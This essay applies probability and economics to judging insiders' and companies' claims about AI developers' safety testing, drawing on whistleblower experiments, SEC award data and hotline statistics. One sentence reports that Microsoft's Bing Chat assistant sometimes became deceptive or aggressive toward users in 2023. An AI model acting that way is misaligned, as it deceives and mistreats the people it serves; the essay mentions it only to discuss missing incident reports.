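Insiders often make different claims that support each other. Suppose one says that the company cut the tests short and another says that it finished the safety report before the last results came in. An outsider starts with a 10% chance that both claims are true, and each report is 10 times as likely if its claim is true as if it is false. If the truth of either claim would make the other 80% likely, the two reports raise the chance that both are true to about 88%. If it would make the other only one-third likely, they raise it to about 69%, because a looser connection makes it more likely that only one of the claims is true.

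Bovens and Hartmann measure the coherence of a set of reports by how much of the greatest possible boost to confidence it provides. They found that some sets of reports can't be ranked against each other by coherence, because which one provides the larger share of the possible boost depends on how reliable the sources are. Their result also assumes that the sources are independent and have some reliability, which matters because a well-prepared set of lies can be perfectly coherent.

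Agreement can't always make up for weak sources. The impossibility theorems, a group of formal results that Poston (2021) discusses in *Coherence & Confirmation*, are usually read as showing that agreement between reports adds nothing unless each report carries some weight alone. On that reading, if a dozen posts from accounts that might belong to anyone all say that a company cut its tests short, their agreement is no evidence that it did. However, *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) shows that these results do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. If two anonymous posts both mention a power cut on the last day of testing, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. An outsider would still have to consider whether one person wrote both posts.

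### When nobody speaks

Silence is also evidence. In the original case, where one evaluator might speak, the chance of hearing nothing is 0.70 if the company cut the tests short and 0.97 if it did not. The ratio is about 0.72, so silence lowers the estimate from 20% to about 15%. Silence changes the estimate much less than a report does because it is likely in both cases.

Suppose the evaluator had to sign a non-disparagement agreement that cuts the reporting rates to 0.05 and 0.005. Her silence then leaves the estimate at about 19%, so the outsider learns almost nothing from it. If she speaks anyway, her report still has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the estimate to 71%. An outsider who doesn't know about the agreement will find her silence more reassuring than it should be.

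A gag clause may not reduce true and false reports equally. People who invent accusations may be careless about contracts. If the clause cut the rate of true reports to 0.05 but the rate of false ones only to 0.015, a report would raise the estimate to 45%. But a speaker who has to consult a lawyer before breaking her contract may check her facts more carefully. If the false-report rate were 0.001 and the true-report rate were still 0.05, the estimate would reach 93%.

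### How many people could have spoken

So far there has been only one possible speaker, but in a large organisation somebody will probably complain whatever the company does. Suppose that 100 evaluators took part in the tests and that each decides separately whether to speak, with the original rates of 0.30 and 0.03. If the company completed the tests, the chance that at least one evaluator falsely says it cut them short is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If it did cut them short, a complaint is practically certain. Learning only that somebody complained therefore moves the estimate just from 20% to 21%. With ten evaluators it would move to 48%, and with one, as before, to 71%.

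An outsider who knows how many of the evaluators spoke can learn more. The table gives the estimates for a team of ten.

| Evaluators who report that the company cut the tests short | Estimate if all are free to speak | Estimate if all have gag clauses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 14% |
| One | 12% | 62% |
| Two | 65% | 95% |
| Three | 96% | over 99% |

If all ten insiders are free to speak, a single complaint leaves the estimate below the original 20%, because the silence of the other nine is stronger evidence than the complaint. If gag clauses bind them, that silence is weak evidence, and the complaint raises the estimate above 20%.

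These figures apply only if all ten people knew how long the tests lasted and decided independently whether to speak. If only two of them saw the schedule, the silence of the other eight is irrelevant. If all ten fear the same manager, their silences are hardly ten separate pieces of evidence. The weight of the silence depends on how many people had access and could realistically have spoken, which may be very different from the number of employees.

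Selection affects praise in the same way. A company with thousands of employees can almost always find one who sincerely thinks its safety work is excellent, so a quotation from that employee in a press release is very weak evidence. Outsiders would learn much more from surveying a random sample of the testing team.

### Talk between people with different interests

The reporting rates above are assumptions. Economists have tried to work out how much a speaker's statements can convey, given her interests. They call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it.

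*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who knows her own ability and is applying to a firm that has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability, so the firm learns nothing from her claim.

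Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cases where the interests of speaker and listener partly overlap. They showed that the speaker then reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. In general, the closer the two sides' interests, the more the listener can learn.

To see why precision is lost, suppose the former evaluator has scored the tests from 0 for thorough to 100 for worthless, and that every score was equally likely beforehand. She wants the public to think the tests were 10 points worse than they were, perhaps because alarm would help a law she favours. She can't credibly state an exact score, because the public would subtract 10 points and she would then have a reason to add 20. But she can credibly choose between two verdicts if the public takes "acceptable" to mean a score between 0 and 30, with an average of 15, and "bad" to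 mean one between 30 and 100, with an average of 65. If the true score is 25, she wants people to believe 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she truthfully says "acceptable". In the standard version of the model, no finer set of verdicts would work with a bias of 10 points, and with a bias of 25 or more, the public would learn nothing from what she said.

For a spokesperson who wants the tests to look 10 points better, the ranges reverse, so "acceptable" covers scores from 0 to 70 and "bad" covers only those above 70. So when the critic says "bad" and the company says "acceptable", both may be using the words as their listeners should expect, and the true score could be anywhere between 30 and 70.

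The model assumes that the listener knows how far the speaker wants to shift opinion, but outsiders can only guess this, for critics and companies alike. It also assumes that speakers lie whenever lying benefits them, and real people seem to be more honest than that. In laboratory tests, Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, found that speakers conveyed less as their interests moved away from the listener's, as the theory predicts, but that their messages were consistently more informative than predicted. Farrell and Rabin point out that, in theory, a rational listener can always treat cheap talk as meaningless. They add that people in practice start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

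### Statements that cost something

Few insiders can make a claim without some sacrifice or risk. They may give up money or risk a lawsuit, and economists have studied when such sacrifices and risks make a claim more credible. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) is the classic model. In its standard form, as Kurlat and Scheuer summarise it, education is purely wasteful but harder for less productive workers to get, so an employer can treat a degree as evidence that a worker is productive. A sacrifice is informative only if people making false claims are less willing to make it. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2005) builds on earlier work showing that speakers can sometimes convey more if they can destroy some of their own money.

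Giving up shares in order to speak, as Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to do when he left OpenAI, is good evidence of sincerity, since few people would pay a large sum to spread a story they knew to be false. It is much weaker evidence that the speaker is right, because a sincere but mistaken person may be just as willing to pay. Suppose half the false reports in the worked case are lies and half are honest mistakes. A sacrifice that deterred every liar and no honest speaker would double the ratio to 20 and raise the estimate from 71% to 83%. A larger sacrifice could not raise the estimate further unless it also made people check their facts.

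Outsiders should also ask what the speaker gained. Giving up shares worth a million dollars is a smaller sacrifice for someone who has already sold ten million dollars' worth, or who can expect a well-paid job with the company's critics.

Legal risk makes a report more credible only if the risk is greater for false statements than for true ones. This is generally so with defamation, because truth is a defence. A confidentiality agreement can have the opposite effect, since an accurate account of a secret test breaches it and an invented one may not. A speaker who defies such an agreement shows determination, but the legal risk she takes is not in itself evidence that her report is accurate.

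Companies can send costly signals too. A developer can announce for free that safety is its top priority, but it loses money when it delays a profitable release to finish a test. A developer that cared little about the result would be less willing to accept that loss.

### Good news that a company could prove

Sometimes a developer could settle a dispute by publishing a record. Milgrom studied this situation using the example of a salesman who can withhold information about a product but can't falsify it. Suppose a developer tested its model for one, two or three weeks, the public considers each equally likely, and the developer can publish the testing log at no cost. If the public assumed that a silent developer had tested for two weeks, the average, a developer that had tested for three would gain by publishing. The public would then infer that a silent developer had tested for only one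 or two weeks, so one that had tested for two would also gain by publishing. Only a developer that had tested for one week would stay silent, and the public could infer this from its silence. Milgrom used the term "extreme skepticism" for the listener's assumption that anything the speaker withholds is very unfavourable.

The argument requires that publishing has no drawbacks for a company and that outsiders can tell when it is withholding something. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that publishing details of safeguards could expose security weaknesses, and that developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. A careful company and a careless one may therefore both stay silent. If a careless company would withhold its results with probability 0.90 and a careful one with probability 0.60, silence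 would raise an outsider's estimate of the probability that the company is careless from 20% to only 27%. The number of days spent on testing reveals no security weakness, so a refusal to give that figure is more suspicious.

Outsiders can sometimes tell that information is missing. After Microsoft launched its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, users found that it sometimes became deceptive or aggressive. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says that Microsoft never published a report on the incident. Because outsiders knew about the incident, they could draw conclusions from the lack of a report. They usually can't do this for an internal test they have never heard of. A company can also choose not to run a test, so that it has no bad results to withhold.

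*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, distinguishes uneven silence, where some changes go unlisted, from directional silence, where the omissions tend to favour the company. People who write a list of changes record those they intended and may overlook others, but such oversights would produce only the first kind of silence. An outsider who finds ten unannounced changes can therefore get some evidence of whether the omissions were accidental by counting how many weakened a commitment.

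Listeners are often less suspicious of silence than they should be under Milgrom's theory. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they weren't told, unless they got repeated feedback. People who follow AI developers rarely get such feedback, because the facts behind a company's silence may never come out.

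A developer could let outsiders verify favorable claims about its safety practices without making its secrets public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses reviews in which outside evaluators examine a company's safety work from within. The developer could have a limited time to point out factual errors and request the removal of sensitive details, while the evaluators kept control of the published text. Where such a review is practical, secrecy is a weaker excuse for offering no evidence.

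Milgrom's argument also applies to critics. If the former evaluator says she has the testing schedule but won't show it to anyone, an outsider may wonder whether it supports her. A gag clause or the risk of exposing a colleague could explain her refusal, just as security could explain the company's. But neither the clause nor the risk would normally stop her from describing the schedule precisely enough for the company to confirm or deny the dates.

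## Motives and false reports: experiments and case studies

People who doubt a former employee or a company spokesperson often point to what that person stands to gain. Such a motive matters only if it makes false reports more likely relative to true ones. Real cases seldom show whether it does, because investigators often can't establish which reports were false. In laboratory experiments, researchers know what happened, so they can count the false reports.

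### An experiment in which employees could lie

In *Whistleblower Protection* (2018), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider had 600 participants, nearly all students in Hamburg, play a game about a firm. In each of 30 rounds, a computer formed groups of an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could break a fictitious law and gain 50 points at the bystander's expense. The employee decided whether to ask for an investigation if the employer broke the law, and whether to ask for one if the employer did not. The prosecutor saw only the request, and could spend 20 points on an investigation that revealed whether the employer had broken the law. An employer who was caught was fined 60 points.

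The employer could then dismiss the employee, who would lose a wage of 40 points. Half the employees were low performers, who produced 30 points for the employer, and the other half were high performers, who produced 80. A replacement would have produced 70, so employers had a financial reason to dismiss every low performer and keep every high performer.

The researchers varied what protected an employee from dismissal. In one version, nothing did. In a second, any report did, whether true or false. This was a simplified form of laws that protect employees who reasonably believe what they report. In a third, a report protected the employee only if an investigation confirmed it. The table shows how often employees reported in each version and the likelihood ratios calculated from those rates.

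| Protection from dismissal | Employee | Reported real misbehaviour | Reported misbehaviour that had not happened | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low performer | 76% | 23% | 3.3 |
| None | High performer | 64% | 14% | 4.6 |
| For any report | Low performer | 97% | 81% | 1.2 |
| For any report | High performer | 89% | 38% | 2.3 |
| Only for a confirmed report | Low performer | 92% | 19% | 4.8 |
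| Only for a confirmed report | High performer | 80% | 5% | 16 |

When any report protected them from dismissal, low performers accused innocent employers 81% of the time. An outsider who initially saw a 20% chance that an employer was guilty would raise that estimate only to 23% after a low performer's report. When only confirmed reports gave protection, the same outsider would raise it to 55%. Low performers had as much reason to fear dismissal in both versions, so a strong motive alone did not make their reports unreliable; they became unreliable when a false report gave the same protection as a true one.

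The share of reports that were true fell from 71% without protection to 58% when any report earned protection. Prosecutors investigated 65% of reports instead of 93%, apparently because they had noticed the drop. Employees reported more of the real misbehaviour, but employers misbehaved no less often.

The false reports from high performers are harder to explain, because employers almost never dismissed a high performer who had stayed silent. Of the 44 participants who faced this choice when any report brought protection, 16 never filed a false report and 10 always did. Those 10 were more risk-averse, by half a standard deviation on average, so they may have been protecting themselves against dismissal even though it was very unlikely. Concern for the employer did little to prevent false reports. They were about as common in a version where the employer lost 10 points for each investigation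 as in an otherwise identical version without that loss.

Employees in the experiment always knew what the employer had done, so every false report was a lie. The experiment therefore doesn't cover honest mistakes, which matter outside the laboratory. Participants also faced no penalty for lying, even when an investigation exposed them. An engineer who accuses a developer under her own name risks her reputation, so the 81% rate is probably far too high for people like her.

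### Rewards and the people they bring forward

Critics of whistleblowers (people who report wrongdoing in an organisation) mention money more than any other motive. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, tested this motive with groups of five players who started with 100 points each. The first player could change the distribution so that he and the second player had 120 points, the third had 60 and the other two still had 100. The second, third and fourth players could each offer to spend six points to inform the fifth, who could then take points away from the first.

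Without any incentive, 33% were willing to inform. A reward of 10 points raised the figure to 77%, and a reward of 50 points raised it to 89%. Fines for staying silent had a slightly stronger effect than rewards. An instruction to report, with no money attached, raised the figure to 55%.

Players could only report what had really happened, so the experiment can't show whether rewards encourage lies. It does show that, without incentives, 71% of the players who had lost points were willing to inform, compared with 18% of those who were unaffected and 12% of those who had gained. Players who had lost points therefore made up about 70% of the willing informants, so a listener who distrusted anyone with a grievance would have distrusted most of the informants, even though all of them would have told the truth.

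In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) added public opinion to a whistleblowing experiment. They assigned 471 people to be either members of small firms or members of the public. A manager could double the firm's fund by breaking the law, which cost each of six members of the public 2 units of money. Employees shared in the gain, but could pay 5 units to have the manager fined 14. In some sessions, whistleblowers received 10 units. In some sessions, members of the public could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face.

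When the public couldn't send faces, the reward raised the share of employees willing to report from 19% to 59% if the public didn't know that the crime had cost it money, but made no difference if the public knew. The prospect of being judged lowered reporting by about 16 percentage points when the public was unaware of its losses, perhaps because employees expected to look like snitches. Someone who reports that a developer skipped a safety test may have the same worry if no accident has followed, since few people will feel that the company has harmed them. Butler and colleagues asked employees only what they would do if the manager broke the law, so employees in this experiment, too, had no way to make a false accusation.

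Payment can also discourage reporting. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance, with payment for some of them. He found that a moral aversion to taking money for harming others could reverse the effect of the payment.

### Penalties for lying

Whether a reward attracts liars depends on how likely they are to succeed and what happens to them if they fail. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) presents a model in which courts sometimes clear the guilty and punish the innocent, and an employee who loses may then face a case for defamation or perjury.

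As a simplified example, suppose the reward is $1 million, a court accepts 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and anyone whose claim fails pays a penalty. A liar would receive $100,000 in rewards on average, so a penalty of more than about $111,000 makes lying unprofitable. At that penalty, an honest employee would still gain about $778,000 on average.

Suppose the court is less accurate and accepts 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones. The penalty must then be about $667,000 to deter liars, and the honest employee's expected gain falls to about $333,000. If she thinks her employer's retaliation will cost her more than that, she will say nothing.

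In the full model, larger rewards likewise require larger penalties for lying, and both must increase if retaliation is severe. If the standard of proof is too strict, nobody reports, and if it is too lax, employees report whether or not the firm is guilty. In either case, firms break the law because obeying it gains them nothing. Buccirossi and colleagues concluded that reward programmes are unsuitable where courts are inaccurate.

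The same economists wrote in a VoxEU column that false reports had not been a major problem in American reward programmes. An article from FREE Policy Briefs mentions very few cases, all anecdotal. The two sources are not independent, because both draw on the same overview, which Spagnolo co-wrote. Counts of proven false reports also leave out those that were never detected. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that rewards lead to large numbers of proven fabrications, but it doesn't establish how often false reports occur.

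Most public accusations against AI developers are made outside this system. A former employee who talks to a newspaper gets no share of a fine, so she has no reason to lie for that reward. But a court usually won't examine what she said, so the risk of court scrutiny does little to deter her from lying.

### Sincere manner

Outsiders who watch an interview probably can't tell reliably whether the speaker is lying. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without training or special equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they were inclined to believe what they heard.

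By these figures, people believe 61% of truths and 53% of lies, so an impression of sincerity has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15. In the earlier example, where a former evaluator's accusation raised an outsider's estimate to 71%, finding her sincere on television would raise it to 74% at most. The real effect would be smaller because someone who is honestly mistaken looks as sincere as someone who is right. An impression that she was lying would lower the estimate to about 67%.

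Later work gives no reason to rely more on a speaker's manner. Timothy Luke argued in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) that small samples and selective publication have probably exaggerated the differences between how liars and honest people behave. Many of the experiments used strangers telling low-stakes lies, so a listener who knows the speaker well might detect lies better. But an outsider rarely knows the speaker, whether she is a nervous engineer or an executive who has rehearsed with a press team. A transcript that lets the outsider check the dates she gives is more useful than a video of her speaking.

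### Motives in real cases

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. Beri typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports, and recorded a motive only where the evidence seemed strong.

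At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, at least 33% a grudge and 27% a financial motive. Many had more than one. Money may have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who correctly reported that Bernard Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. The share with a financial motive might have been higher if more people had been able to claim a reward, but only four used a legal process that could have paid them.

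Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, a range that reflects cases with too little information to decide. The most common forms were harassment and unjust dismissal, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half but helped the careers of at least 17%, so an outsider can't assume that everyone who speaks out ends up worse off.

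Beri and Baker warn that their sample contains only successful tips. It therefore can't show how often whistleblowers are accurate, or whether those with moral motives are more accurate than those with grudges. Suppose a third of the people who make true accusations hold a grudge, as in this sample. Learning that an accuser holds one would halve the odds that she is right only if two-thirds of the people who make false accusations hold one. The sample can't show that share because it includes no failed accusations, but it does show that grudges are common among people whose reports led to action.

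The cases were also famous, and journalists may prefer stories about principled people. Whistleblowers have reason to describe their own motives as noble. The researchers tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case, but they could not observe anyone's motives directly.

In 2010, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published interviews with 26 whistleblowers against drug companies, with similar results. The whistleblowers had brought qui tam suits, in which a private person sues on the US government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. According to Beri and Baker, the whistleblowers' three leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism, and half reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Notably, people who could have become rich put other motives first, but these motives are self-reported.

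Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied people's actions rather than their stated motives. They read about 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had first brought each one to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, in 7%. The researchers attribute employees' larger share partly to access, since employees come across information in their ordinary work that outsiders would have to search for.

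Money made a large difference. In healthcare, where qui tam rewards are more likely because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The successful qui tam whistleblowers in the sample received $46.7 million on average. Another selfish motive for some employees was avoiding legal liability for a fraud they had been involved in.

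Although nearly all the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, most of these reports were probably well founded, because the researchers had excluded suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. The possibility of a reward therefore seems to have brought out much real information. But the exclusions also removed most of the unfounded accusations, so the study can't show whether rewards increased those too.

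Employees also took serious risks by speaking out. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities as a result. If these allegations are even roughly correct, speaking out is not an easy way to earn money, even when there is a prospect of a reward.

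### How large a discount

The case for discounting a claim is strongest when the speaker benefits from making it whether or not it is true. In the experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, protecting anyone who made a report divided the likelihood ratio by about 2 for high performers and 2.8 for low performers. A discount of this size would reduce the ratio for the former evaluator's report from 10 to between about 3.6 and 5. The report would then raise the outsider's estimate from 20% to between 47% and 56%, instead of to 71%. This discount might be appropriate if the evaluator had filed her complaint just after learning that she was about to lose her job, under a law that protected anyone who complained.

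Outsiders should apply little or no discount to an insider's claim when the insider benefits only if it is proven. Employees who gained protection only from confirmed reports were at least as reliable as those who could gain nothing. A qui tam reward is similar, as long as courts are reasonably accurate. However, companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid expense or bad publicity, so an insider hoping for a settlement can profit without proof.

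The evidence on grudges justifies only a small discount. The closest comparison in the experiments is between low and high performers when no report could save their jobs. Low performers, whom employers nearly always dismissed, had a ratio of 3.3, compared with 4.6 for high performers. A similar reduction would lower the evaluator's ratio to about 7 and the outsider's estimate to 64%. This comparison is rough, because a player who expects to lose 40 points is less angry than an engineer whose manager has ended her career. A larger discount requires evidence about the individual, such as an earlier accusation that proved false.

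Insiders who act from moral conviction are less likely to lie, but their conviction doesn't justify much extra confidence in what they report. It doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and someone convinced that a company is dangerous may interpret ambiguous events as signs of danger.

Reassurances from a company call for the same treatment. A spokesperson is paid to reassure people whether or not the reassurance is true, at least until somebody disproves it, and employees with shares have a similar interest. This is the main argument for asking departing AI staff to disclose their shareholdings, but it applies equally to those who stay and praise the company. None of these experiments let participants give a false reassurance, so discounting reassurances by a factor of two or three rests on analogy rather than measurement. An outsider who has already allowed for the speaker's interests when estimating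 how often such people make false statements should not discount for them again.

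## How tips to securities regulators and company hotlines turn out

After allowing for a speaker's motives, an outsider still needs a starting estimate of how often accusations of this kind prove true. Nobody has measured that for AI developers, but regulators and companies in other industries handle thousands of tips and publish some of the results. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people for information about breaches of securities law and reports on the programme every year. Many companies run hotlines on which staff can report misconduct, and NAVEX, a firm that supplies hotlines, collects data on how its customers judged the reports they received.

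### From tip to award

Anyone can send the SEC a tip, even if they don't work for the company. Enforcement staff may open an investigation, use the information in an existing one, or do nothing. If an investigation leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions, the SEC normally posts a notice online, and people who think their tips contributed can apply for an award. Staff issue a preliminary determination on each application, and the commission then issues a final order. The awards for one action total 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects.

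The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a successful applicant who explained complicated transactions among many entities, pointed staff to key witnesses and documents, and helped them prepare subpoenas. The applicant received no payment because the SEC had collected nothing by the time of the final order.

Applicants can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether their tip was true. The SEC turns down people who came forward only after it had asked them about the matter, and people whose information was not original. It also refuses an award if the tip never reached the enforcement staff or the staff didn't use it. In the fiscal year ending 30 September 2025, the SEC made awards to 48 people and refused 275, a success rate of 15%. A refusal is no evidence that the applicant told the SEC anything false, because people apply only after the SEC has brought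 a successful case, and the dispute is usually about who helped.

The SEC reduced four of the awards because the whistleblowers had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. They had an obvious interest in shifting blame, but their information was still good enough to earn an award.

### Why 0.2% is not an accuracy rate

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. The same two had sent more than 14,000 of the previous year's roughly 24,980 tips, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, from about 11,000 to about 15,000, while the published total rose by 8%.

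The 48 awards related to 31 enforcement actions. That is about one action for every 480 of the 15,000 tips from everyone else, or 0.2%. For several reasons, this is not the share of tips that prove correct, though someone who wanted to discredit whistleblowers could quote it that way.

Awards and tips from the same year mostly concern different cases. An award follows an investigation, an enforcement action, an application and a ruling, which together usually take years. Because of this delay, awards can rise while enforcement falls. Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026. That was 17 more awards than in the previous year, although new enforcement actions fell 22%, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. A success rate for part of a year can also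 mislead. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

The SEC also has far too few staff to act on thousands of accurate tips. In November 2026 it announced that it had filed 348 enforcement actions in the past fiscal year. Of these, 113 were follow-on proceedings to bar or suspend people because of earlier convictions, injunctions or other orders, which leaves 235 new cases. If a different whistleblower had prompted each new case and earned an award, the ratio of awards to 15,000 tips would be only 1.6%, so it would stay below 2% even if every tip were true. Several accurate tips about one fraud also lead to just one action, and a proven violation with sanctions of $900,000 leads to no award.

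What happens to a tip also depends on the regulator's priorities. Randall (2026), in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, reported that actions against public companies fell by 71% in fiscal 2026. A change in the accuracy of tips is unlikely to explain so large a drop in one year. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says that the SEC's leaders were encouraging staff to open cases that fit their stated priorities. Outten & Golden, a firm that represents whistleblowers, points to the SEC's lean enforcement staff and disbanded units. An employee with an accurate tip on a subject outside those priorities may never hear back.

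Most tips to the SEC are unlike an insider's claim about an employer. Tipsters classed 28% as market manipulation and 27% as offering fraud, which means deceiving people to sell them an investment. Only 11% concerned companies' disclosures and accounts, the category in which an employee's inside knowledge seems most useful. Defrauded investors and strangers who notice odd trading can also file tips, so even if outsiders knew how many of the programme's tips were accurate, they would learn little about the accuracy of tips from employees.

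### What happened to the companies that employees accused

Some researchers have looked at what later happened at the accused companies, which is better evidence of whether the accusations were accurate. In *Whistle-Blowing* (2010), Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal studied companies that employees had publicly accused of financial misconduct. Over the five days around the news, the companies' share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market, and by 7.3% when the accusation was earnings manipulation. Compared with similar companies, the accused companies later corrected their published accounts more often, and shareholders sued them more often.

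A fall in the share price shows that investors took an accusation seriously, but they may only have expected legal bills and bad publicity. Restated earnings are better evidence, because the company is admitting that its original figures were wrong. But an accusation also prompts auditors and lawyers to examine the company, and they may find errors that would have gone unnoticed at a company nobody had accused. The comparison supports the view that these employees had often noticed real problems, but it doesn't establish what share of them were right.

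Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) studied companies that regulators had already pursued, in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*. An early version covered 1,133 firms that faced enforcement by the SEC or the Justice Department between 1978 and 2012. The law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck notes that 145 of them, or 13%, had at least one whistleblower complaint. In the published paper, they found that cases with a whistleblower ended in higher fines for firms and employees and longer prison sentences for executives, and that regulators began proceedings sooner.

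According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, the early version also reported that whistleblowers prolonged investigation and enforcement by ten months on average, perhaps because they gave regulators more to investigate. This longer duration is compatible with cases starting earlier.

Both results suggest that whistleblowers supplied useful information, although employees may also be more likely to speak up about the worst frauds, which would attract heavier penalties anyway. An outsider can learn from the study what whistleblowers add to a case that regulators think is sound. It doesn't provide a base rate for how often accusations lead to such cases, because it covers only firms that faced enforcement and leaves out accusations that regulators examined and dropped.

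### Complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Fan, Hilary and Ma studied meritless complaints by comparing them with valid ones, using complaints filed between 2010 and 2016 under Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting. Valid complaints reduced a company's market value, while meritless ones had no significant effect. They concluded that investors distinguish between the two.

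*Do Meritless Whistleblower Claims Hurt Companies and Shareholders?*, the study's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports inferring merit from the SEC's decision to accept or reject each complaint. But the complaints came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates complaints under Section 806. As OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022) makes clear, the agency handles complaints of retaliation, in which an employee says the company punished her for reporting suspected fraud. If OSHA's decisions define merit, a "meritless" complaint is one in which the agency did not find unlawful retaliation, which may not show whether the company's accounts were sound.

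An employee who is fired for reporting a reasonable suspicion of fraud can win a retaliation case even if the accounts turn out to be in order. An employee who reported real fraud can still lose if the company shows that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Over one five-year period, OSHA investigated 26,421 whistleblower complaints of all kinds and found merit in slightly less than 2%, according to another article on JD Supra. That figure leaves out complaints that settled early, and employers have most reason to settle the strong ones. Mondaq's *Whistle While You Work OSHA Whistleblower Liability Expands* adds that many complainants never reply when OSHA sends them the employer's response, so the agency dismisses their complaints. Investigators persuade others to withdraw. The 2% figure therefore has much the same defect as the SEC's 0.2%, because it counts the complaints that got through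 a procedure.

Fan and colleagues also found that companies that had faced meritless complaints were less likely to restate their accounts in later years. They attribute this to closer monitoring by auditors and directors, and report evidence that such monitoring increased. A simpler explanation for part of the difference may be that some of these companies had sound accounts to begin with. If so, OSHA's verdict on retaliation would be weak evidence about whether the underlying accusation was true.

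### What companies conclude about hotline reports

A hotline report is much more likely to get a verdict than a tip to the SEC, and to get it sooner. In NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), the median time to close a case is 28 days. The data cover 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees received in 2025. About 92% were allegations, and the rest were inquiries.

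NAVEX calls a report substantiated if an investigation finds it correct or partly correct. Its substantiation rate is the share of substantiated reports among those that the organisation either substantiated or found inaccurate. The median organisation's rate was 44%. The middle half of organisations had rates from 28% to 62%, and a tenth had rates of 8% or below.

NAVEX's calculation leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. Suppose a company receives 100 allegations, confirms 35, rejects 45 and closes 20 for lack of information. NAVEX's method gives 35 out of 80, or 44%. If the company judged those 80 correctly, the share of accurate allegations could be from 35% to 55%, depending on how many of the other 20 were accurate.

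The rate also depends heavily on the subject. The table shows the share of reports on each subject that came from anonymous employees or others, and the share that the organisations substantiated. These percentages pool reports from all organisations, so they are not directly comparable with the median of 44%.

| Subject of the report | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
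| Insider trading | 30% | 79% |
| Misuse of company assets | 21% | 74% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Confidential information | 21% | 73% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
| Health and safety at work | 30% | 64% |
| Accounting and auditing | 29% | 46% |
| Harassment | 41% | 45% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |

Most of the subjects near the top involve events that leave traces. An investigator can look up a share purchase or check whether equipment is missing. To confirm discrimination or retaliation, the investigator has to establish why a manager did something, and the manager will usually offer another reason. This fits the difference between claims about events and claims about motives or culture. It doesn't show that employees are less honest about retaliation than about theft, because a true claim about a motive is harder to prove.

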